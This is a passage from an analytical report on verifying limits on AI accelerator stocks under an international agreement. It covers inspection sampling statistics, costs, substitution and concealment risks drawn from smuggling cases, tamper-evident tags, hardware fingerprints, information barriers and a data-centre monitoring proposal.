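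The whole plan takes an experienced inspector about 53 hours, compared with about 128 hours for using tomography on all 1,094 assemblies. Krieger and colleagues consider even 53 hours unrealistic and warn that the plan may not be feasible. Lowering the detection probability to 50% would reduce the time to 17 hours.

Their other examples show why each instrument matters. In a pond with 2,000 assemblies, removing the digital viewer from the plan raised the number of tomography measurements from 560 to 1,072. Another plan examined every assembly, 1,980 with the simple viewer and 20 with tomography, but had only about a 3% chance of detecting a diverter who left a few pins in each one.

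### A mixed plan for accelerators

The same approach could reduce the number of teardowns. Suppose an inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting hidden capability equal to that of 1,000 accelerators in a stock of 100,000. The owner could leave 1,000 units unmodified, which an X-ray would reveal, or make subtle alterations that only a teardown would reveal, such as adding a hidden connection. If a subtle alteration restores at most a quarter of a unit's lost capability, the owner would need to alter at least 4,000 units.

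Finding one of 4,000 units takes 75 teardowns. Finding one of 1,000 unmodified units takes 300 examinations, which can be teardowns or X-rays, so the inspector needs 225 X-rays in addition to the 75 teardowns. This plan gives at least a 95% chance of detection whichever method the owner chooses.

An owner would gain nothing by mixing unmodified and subtly altered units. With 500 unmodified units and 2,000 subtly altered ones, for example, the 225 X-rays would find none of these units about 32% of the time, and the 75 teardowns would find none about 15% of the time. Both checks would fail together about 5% of the time, the same as before.

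Krieger and colleagues also tried a mixed diversion in their fuel pond. A plan designed for a 50% chance of detecting equal removals had an 85% or 91% chance of detecting the mixed diversion, depending on the order in which inspectors chose assemblies for each instrument. They leave open whether equal removals are always the worst case.

The number of teardowns depends heavily on how much capability an owner can restore without an X-ray revealing it. If that limit were half of a unit's capability rather than a quarter, the owner would need only 2,000 altered units, and 75 teardowns would catch them 78% of the time, so the inspector would need 150. If an owner could restore a unit completely without changes visible on an X-ray, all 300 examinations would have to be teardowns. Nobody has measured this limit for a real accelerator, and it probably differs between types of downgrade.

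The X-ray's sensitivity matters less. If X-rays caught only 90% of the unmodified units they examined, 250 would do the work of 225.

### False alarms

The sampling formulas treat a single violating unit as detection, which keeps the sample small. It also means that one mistake can make an honest owner look guilty. If the test wrongly flags a compliant unit with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n examinations is:

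P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a test wrongly flags 1% of unmodified units (f = 1%), an honest owner would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 examinations. With f = 0.1%, the chance would be 26%. Keeping it below 5% would require a test that wrongly flags no more than about one unit in 5,850, and demonstrating that rate would take a very large trial.

Inspectors might instead accuse an owner only after several flags. In this example, a stock with no violating units would produce three flags on average, and a stock with 1,000 would produce about six. To keep false accusations below 5%, the inspectors would have to wait for seven flags, and they would then catch an owner with 1,000 violating units only about 39% of the time.

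A second test on flagged units works much better. If it also wrongly flags 1% of compliant units, independently of the first, the chance of a false accusation in 300 examinations falls to about 3%. But the second test can also wrongly clear a violating unit. If both tests have a sensitivity of 95%, the combined sensitivity is about 90%, and the sample must grow from 300 to 332. A teardown is an obvious choice for the second test, since only about three units would need one.

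The parties would also have to decide what happens after a confirmed violation. The IAEA manual mentions checking every item in the affected group, letting the facility correct its records before another inspection, and estimating how much the discrepancy matters. At 95% confidence, one confirmed violating unit in a sample of 300 is compatible with anything from about 10 to about 1,800 violating units in a stock of 100,000, so inspectors would need a larger sample to distinguish an oversight from a serious violation.

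### Violating units at one site

Keeping all the violating units in one data centre would not help an owner avoid detection if inspectors sampled at random from a single list of every declared unit, because each unit would have the same chance of selection wherever it was.

Visiting only some sites can lower the chance of detection. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators are spread evenly over ten sites, and inspectors choose five sites at random and examine 60 units at each. If the owner has spread 1,000 violating units evenly across the sites, the chance of detection is still about 95%. If all 1,000 are at one site, it falls to about 50%, because inspectors have only a 50% chance of choosing that site.

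Taking a separate sample at every site avoids this. If one site has 60,000 units and another has 40,000, the formula with r = 1,000 gives 180 and 120 samples, the same total as before. The IAEA proves that the overall detection probability holds however a diverter divides the material among groups. In one of its examples, a diverter takes material from three groups, and inspectors have a 45%, 14% and 81% chance of missing the loss in each, but only a 4.9% chance of missing all three.

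Trimming each sample to the exact minimum can break this guarantee when the threshold is only a few items. Krieger and colleagues designed separate plans for two classes of fuel, each with a 90% chance of detection, and found that a diverter who took some from both faced only an 88% chance. The drop came from rounding, because the diverter had to open three assemblies to take 8 kg from the richer class but only two to take 6 kg. With hundreds of violating units, rounding would hardly matter.

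Sampling each site separately means examining many more chips if the parties want stronger assurance about each site. To have a 95% chance of detecting 100 violating units at any one of the ten sites, inspectors would need to examine 296 chips at each, or 2,960 in total.

Violating units could also be clustered within a site, so it would be better to examine one accelerator in each of 300 servers than to save time by examining every accelerator in fewer servers. Many servers hold eight accelerators. If the owner had filled whole servers with violating units, examining all eight accelerators in each of 38 servers would cover over 300 accelerators but give only a 32% chance of detection.

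Inspectors with intelligence about a particular site may want to visit it more often. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, study how to search for a single hidden item when some places are more suspicious than others. If searchers choose places at random and may return to the same one, they do best to choose each place with a probability proportional to the square root of how suspicious it is. A site that is four times as suspicious as another should therefore get twice as many visits.

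Suppose one of ten sites has a 50% chance of being the violating site and the other nine split the remaining 50% equally. The square-root rule would find the violating site after eight visits on average, according to their formulas. Choosing sites with equal probability would take ten. Choosing them in direct proportion to suspicion would also take ten, because inspectors would keep returning to the most suspicious site. Visiting each site once, starting with the most suspicious, would take 3.5. These results assume that exactly one site is in violation, that a visit always reveals the violation, and that the owner does not react to the inspectors' choices. A state that could guess where inspectors would go might move its violating units, so every site should have some chance of a visit.

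### Repeat inspections

If violating chips stay in place, a new random sample gives inspectors another chance to find them. Two inspections that each have a 95% chance of detection would both miss them 0.25% of the time. Four quarterly samples of 75 chips would give about the same chance of detection over a year as one sample of 300. If the parties want 95% detection within each quarter, inspectors must examine 300 chips every quarter, or 1,200 a year.

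An owner might try to escape detection by using fewer accelerators for longer. Shavit calculates that this would reduce the detection probability by less than 5%, because each accelerator would face more rounds of inspection. This result assumes that units stay in violation throughout, so it would not hold if an owner could swap them before the inspectors drew their sample.

Repeated teardowns would use up little of the stock. At 75 a year, a stock of 100,000 would lose 0.75% in ten years.

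### What the inspections would cost

The cost depends mostly on the number of teardowns. The figures assume that each X-ray examination costs $1,000 and each limited teardown costs $50,000, including about $31,000 for the lost accelerator. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) confirms that AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The table applies the mixed plan to a stock of 100,000 chips, again assuming that subtle alterations restore at most a quarter of a chip's capability.

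| Violation threshold | Teardowns | X-rays | Cost of mixed plan | Cost with teardowns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75 | 225 | $4.0 million | $15 million |
| 100 | 747 | 2,205 | $40 million | $148 million |
| 16 | 4,573 | 12,502 | $241 million | $854 million |

At $31,000 each, the 100,000 accelerators would have cost about $3.1 billion. One round of inspection would cost about 0.1% of that price with a threshold of 1,000, and about 8% with a threshold of 16. The cost scales with the ratio of stock to threshold, so checking a million accelerators for 1,000 violating units would cost about $40 million.

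False alarms would add little to the cost. If 1% of X-rays wrongly flagged a compliant unit and each flag led to a teardown, the cheapest plan would need two or three more teardowns, costing a little over $100,000. The estimates leave out travel, shipping, reference units and the purchase of scanners.

They also leave out disruption to the data centre. If each examination put 100 accelerators out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, 300 examinations would mean a loss of 30,000 accelerator-days, or about 0.08% of the stock's annual capacity. With a threshold of 16, the loss would be nearly 5%.

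## Substituted units, reversed changes and trade secrets

These sample sizes assume that the inspector tests the accelerator that the owner declared, and that it stays as the inspector found it. An owner could break the first assumption by handing over a different unit from the one the inspector chose, and the second by reversing the modification after the inspection. The owner could also keep undeclared accelerators. In each case the test results would be correct, but inspectors would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

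### Replica servers shown to inspectors

American prosecutors describe a large substitution in a smuggling case. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing NVIDIA accelerators to China without export licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China.

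The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouses where the real servers were supposed to be. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) reports that the manufacturer's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Prosecutors allege that these were replicas and that the real equipment had already left. If each one replaced a server with eight accelerators, the audit counted nearly 16,900 accelerators as present when they were somewhere else.

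According to the Justice Department, the group tried to reuse some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after transferring serial-number labels to them. The inspectors were another weakness. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says the indictment accuses one defendant of arranging a "friendly" auditor. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports the allegation that one auditor received photographs and videos of the staged servers while away at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

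Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The third defendant has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, so much of this account is still untested.

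Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates why matching labels to a list is weak evidence of a unit's identity. Opening a replica or switching it on would probably have exposed it, but a state could prepare a much better substitute. It could properly downgrade a few hundred accelerators and present one of those whenever inspectors asked for a unit from the stock. These units would pass an X-ray, a performance test and even a teardown, because they really would be downgraded.

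### Choosing units and taking custody

Swapping a unit takes time, so inspectors should take control of each unit as soon as possible after choosing it. They could draw the sample after arriving at the site and go straight to the chosen rack positions. A well-organised owner who received the serial numbers a day earlier could downgrade exactly those units overnight.

Choosing by position also lets inspectors confirm that a unit they find is on the list, and that a unit on the list is where the owner says it is. The owner's technicians would probably have to shut down each server and disconnect its cooling, with an inspector watching throughout. The inspector would then put the accelerator in a sealed container and stay with it until the examination. An owner's representative should stay too, so that nobody can later accuse the inspectors of altering the unit.

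Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that if checking the optical parts of a data-centre monitoring system requires destructive inspection, operators should be able to replace those parts without a shutdown, so that an inspector can demand one and take it to a laboratory immediately. Keeping a few approved spare accelerators at each site would serve the same purpose and leave the owner with no excuse to delay handing over a unit.

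To protect the owner's secrets, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's working draft also recommends inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. The same arrangement would make a "friendly" auditor less useful to someone trying to cheat.

### Seals, cameras and reflective tags

Inspectors lose custody of the accelerators when they leave the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the IAEA covers the time between visits by keeping nuclear material in containers that reveal tampering, under its own cameras, or both. If these indicate that nobody had access, the agency can treat its earlier count as still correct.

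This should work well for accelerators in storage. Accelerators in use are harder, because technicians need to repair them. A seal across the cooler's screws would show whether anyone had reached the package, but every legitimate repair under the cooler would break it. Inspectors would have to watch those repairs or examine the unit again afterwards. A camera could cover a whole row of racks but might not show what a technician did inside a server.

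A seal also needs a unique identity, or the owner could break it and fit another. Arms control researchers worked on this problem for decades. *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, 2014) lists three purposes for a tag: to identify an item as covered by a treaty, to preserve knowledge of it over time, and to provide evidence of tampering.

The reflective particle tag, from Sandia National Laboratories, is a patch of resin full of shiny mineral grains. Different grains flash depending on the direction of the light. An inspector photographs the patterns when applying the tag and compares them with new photographs at the next visit. A forger would have to reproduce the positions and angles of the grains. Tolk, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, says Sandia designed the tags to resist copying and transfer even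 after years in the hands of a determined adversary. However, another American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, defeated an early version, and Sandia had to improve it.

*Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) describes tests of a reader that automated the comparison. The team ran 1,543 trials on three tags, removing and repositioning the camera each time. The system failed to finish 14% of the trials, mostly because its software could not read the printed label beside the tag. In the other 86%, about 1,327 trials, it confirmed the tag every time. This puts the true rate of wrong rejections below roughly 0.23% at 95% confidence, at least for those three tags in good condition. The trials included no forgeries, so they don't show how often the reader would accept a copy.

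Merkle and colleagues also tested how well the tags stuck to circuit boards and microchips. With a newer epoxy, samples on circuit board broke inside the tag before they came off the board. Heat could be a problem, because the original resin starts to soften at about 50°C, and a busy accelerator runs hotter than that. They tested the newer epoxy's strength only at room temperature and −50°C. An inspector might have to place the tag on a cooler part of the board, but then it would identify only the board, and someone could move the package to another board. A tag bridging the board and the package would be better if it could survive the heat.

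An owner may refuse to let inspectors glue anything to working equipment. Weapon owners' similar concerns about safety and intrusion led Sandia to propose the "Buddy Tag" in the early 1990s, an idea that *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits. The tag stays separate from the warhead, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check that there is one tag for each warhead. A data centre could likewise hold one tag for each declared accelerator, and an accelerator without a tag would be a violation. This would limit the number of accelerators, but it would not identify individual accelerators or show whether someone had reversed their modifications.

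### Fingerprints in the hardware itself

Inspectors can instead identify a unit by irregularities it already has. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed an ultrasonic method of doing this for missiles and bombs. A reader pressed against the surface sends sound into the material and records the echoes. The echo pattern depends on the material at that exact spot, so the item needs no label.

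*Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a test of the technique on five inert training versions of the B61 bomb. The researchers first recorded a signature from each. Staff at a weapons plant then picked one, covered its label and moved it to another room, where the instrument had to identify it. To compare two signatures, the software subtracted each image's average brightness, divided by its standard deviation, aligned the images and added up the differences between corresponding pixels. It scaled the total so that a perfect match would score 0 and two unrelated signatures about 1. Anything below 0.6 counted as a match.

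All ten of the instrument's decisions, eight non-matches and two matches, were correct. This is encouraging but statistically weak. At 95% confidence, eight correct rejections are compatible with a false-match rate of up to 31%, and two correct matches are compatible with missing a genuine item up to 78% of the time. The matching scores were generally 0.3 to 0.4, worse than the typical score of about 0.1, and the researchers could not identify the source of the noise. The reader also had to be within half a millimetre of its original position, which required a special fixture.

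An inspector would need a much lower false-match rate for accelerators because so many units are similar. If one comparison in 1,000 gave a false match, about 100 other units in a stock of 100,000 would match any given fingerprint. An owner with the same type of reader could look for those units.

The ultrasonic reader would need adapting, since its developers designed the metal version for structures more than 2 mm thick. But inspectors' X-ray images may already contain suitable fingerprints, because fine scans show the small voids that form in irregular places in solder joints. Copying this pattern into another package would be extremely difficult. Heat and ageing can change solder, though, so inspectors would have to measure how often a unit stopped matching its own earlier image after months of use. They would also need to compare thousands of different units to estimate how often two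 units would falsely match. Acoustic images of the resin might also work, but they would need the same tests.

The signing key inside an H100 could provide another check on identity, because a substitute die could not produce the right signature unless someone had extracted the key. However, the key identifies only the compute die, so it would not show that an owner had added memory or repaired a link.

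### Changes reversed after the visit

An owner who passes an inspection might restore the accelerators the next day. If inspectors came every three months on fixed dates, the owner could use the restored units for most of the time between visits and disconnect them again just before the next one. Board-level link cuts would suit this tactic best, because a technician can both repair and remake them.

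Unpredictable visits make this riskier. If visits come at random times at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that none occurs during a violation lasting t years is:

P(no visit) = e^(−λt)

With four visits a year, there is a 37% chance that no visit falls within a three-month violation. With twelve a year, the chance falls to 5%. A visit can detect the violation only if the sample includes a restored unit and the test identifies it. Short notice also matters, because an owner with a week's warning could undo many repairs.

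Each new sample should include some units that inspectors have examined before. If inspectors always chose new ones, an owner would know that they could reverse the modifications to any unit already examined without a later inspection finding the change. Re-examining a unit also lets inspectors compare it with its own earlier image, which avoids variation between units.

A confirmed reversal would weaken the earlier results from that stock, even if they were correct at the time. Inspectors would need to take a new sample. Once the owner had downgraded the restored unit again, they would also need a new reference image of it. The parties might also decide that the reversed change was too easy to undo and require a more permanent one.

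### Accelerators outside the declared stock

Recent reports suggest how accelerators could end up outside a declared stock. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 of NVIDIA's recent accelerators, in a Shanghai data centre. The rack's maker, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said that it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). EconoTimes reports a separate case in which Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators entered China.

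These are export-control cases, but a state bound by an agreement could use similar routes to build up a hidden stock of accelerators. Sales records, customs data and intelligence would be the main ways to find it. Tags could help once there was a lead. If every permitted accelerator had a tag, a single untagged one would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to count the whole stock first.

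### What an inspection could give away

Owners and manufacturers may resist CT scans and teardowns because these can expose trade secrets such as package designs, circuit layouts and manufacturing methods. These secrets may belong to a foreign manufacturer that is not a party to the agreement. NVIDIA, for example, might object to Chinese and American inspectors jointly photographing the circuits of an H100 that a Chinese company owns.

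Secrecy is a smaller problem for commercial accelerators than for warheads. Anyone with enough money can buy an H100 and take it apart, and TechInsights already sells analyses of its package. A competitor would learn very little from a coarse X-ray image showing three memory stacks instead of six. Accelerators that a state designs for its own military, or that a company has not yet released, are more sensitive.

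Data could also leak. HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but flash memory and fuses can retain firmware and secret keys. An owner would want to erase the flash before giving up a unit, while inspectors would want to read the firmware first. Inspectors could read the firmware on site and compare it with an approved copy before the owner erased the flash.

Arms inspectors have used X-rays despite such concerns. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors X-rayed rail cars leaving the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to confirm that they carried permitted SS-25 missiles and not banned SS-20s. Checking the number of memory stacks is a fairly similar task. However, governments rejected imaging outright for counting warheads because they considered it too intrusive.

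### Neutral sites and shared equipment

A laboratory in a third country could examine accelerators without giving either side a complete set of images. It might suit teardowns, which need equipment that few data centres would want on site. The owner, the inspectors and perhaps the manufacturer could send representatives, and the laboratory could destroy the remains once everyone had accepted the result.

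But units could be swapped on any journey, so sealed containers and a fingerprint check on arrival would be essential. The host country might also copy what it saw. Cankaya discusses a related choice about where to analyse confidential computing records. A secure room in each facility lets sensitive data stay on site, but it creates more places to protect. A shared site is easier to guard but needs a trusted way to transport the material. For accelerators, putting X-ray machines in the larger data centres and doing teardowns at one neutral laboratory seems a reasonable compromise.

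Neither side would want to rely on a scanner the other had supplied, because the inspectors might fear altered images and the owner might fear secretly kept copies. Each side could examine the machine and seal it between uses. Inspectors could also bring two identical machines and let the owner choose one to take apart. To catch altered images, the inspectors could scan some test units whose condition only they knew.

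### Information barriers and template comparisons

Warhead inspectors face a more acute version of this dilemma because they must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. An information barrier is equipment that makes the sensitive measurement internally and releases only a simple verdict. Cankaya cites two American examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can check, and gives inspectors a yes or no. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

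An information barrier could suit a count of memory stacks. A few detectors could measure how much of an X-ray beam passes through each memory position, and a simple circuit could compare the results with agreed limits. This test may be harder to cheat than a warhead test. Someone faking a warhead only has to add the right material, but an owner hiding memory would have to make a stack full of solder and copper absorb no more X-rays than blank silicon. A CT scan is less suitable because reconstructing it takes a powerful computer and a lot of software, and neither side could check these completely.

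That difficulty applies to warheads too. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that electronic barriers shift the problem to software and components that might contain spyware or hidden functions. Some researchers have therefore tried to protect the secret with physics, using template comparisons in which inspectors check a warhead against a trusted example without learning the design of either.

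A method from Princeton University does this with fast neutrons. Let Tᵢ be the number of neutrons that would reach detector i through the trusted warhead. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count of:

Pᵢ = N − Tᵢ

If the warhead is the same, the neutrons counted in its test bring every detector to N, apart from random noise, and the inspectors see a flat image that contains no design information. A different object would leave some detectors above or below N. To stop the owner from loading false counts, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the template and which on the other warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) also avoids computer encryption. It uses neutron energies at which individual isotopes absorb strongly, so it can detect a change of material.

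Isotopes matter little in an accelerator, but the comparison itself could work with X-rays. The template would be a properly downgraded reference unit, and an extra memory stack would appear as a dark patch in an otherwise flat image. Normal differences between units would also appear, but large detector pixels would mostly average out small variations in solder, so the method might confirm that a stack is missing. It would probably not work for broken microbumps or cut traces, because natural variation and slight misalignment could change the image as much as the modification does. Nobody appears to have tried the method on an accelerator.

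Any barrier also makes a bad result harder to investigate. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a malfunction or a mistake in the analysis, and treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. The draft recommends testing for typical false positives and agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last. For an accelerator, a failed yes-or-no test could lead to a coarse image, then a detailed scan, and finally a teardown at the neutral laboratory, so an honest owner would usually have to reveal very little.

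### Guarding the site instead of inspecting the silicon

Cankaya proposes a system that avoids deep inspection of chips. Guards, cameras and random inspections ensure that equipment in a data centre is correctly installed. Devices on the network cables record cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the data, of all the traffic that crosses them. Inspectors can later pick some of these hashes at random and require the owner to put the original data into a secure room, where computers trusted by different parties repeat the calculation. Seals and hardware fingerprints add protection, but the system never depends on them alone.

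The argument against deep inspection is that nobody can prove the absence of a hidden function in an advanced chip. Cankaya points to malicious changes in doping that add no circuits and are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya also expects that a capable state could secretly practise its attacks on replicas of the inspection equipment, which is a good reason to doubt unguarded seals.

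This is a strong argument against searching a whole compute die for unknown changes and against relying on fuse settings that few people can read, but a much weaker one against counting memory stacks, which are large and in known positions. The proposal is a working draft open to criticism, and the system it describes has not been built. Guarding every large data centre continuously would also be more intrusive than occasional visits.

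Guarding would not prove that a downgrade had taken place. Cankaya includes an optional memory challenge, in which an inspector fills a device's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A slow or wrong answer suggests that the data is not there. But the challenge can prove that no memory is left free only if the inspector already knows the device's capacity. If an accelerator declared at 48 GB had 96 GB, the inspector would fill the first 48 GB and could miss the rest, so someone would still have to look inside the package and count the memory chips.

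Network monitoring has a similar limit. It could show that accelerators were not exchanging prohibited data through the monitored cables, but not that their links would fail if someone connected them. This matters most if an agreement breaks down. A state that expelled the guards could return intact accelerators to full use almost at once, while accelerators with missing memory and severed links would first need repair.
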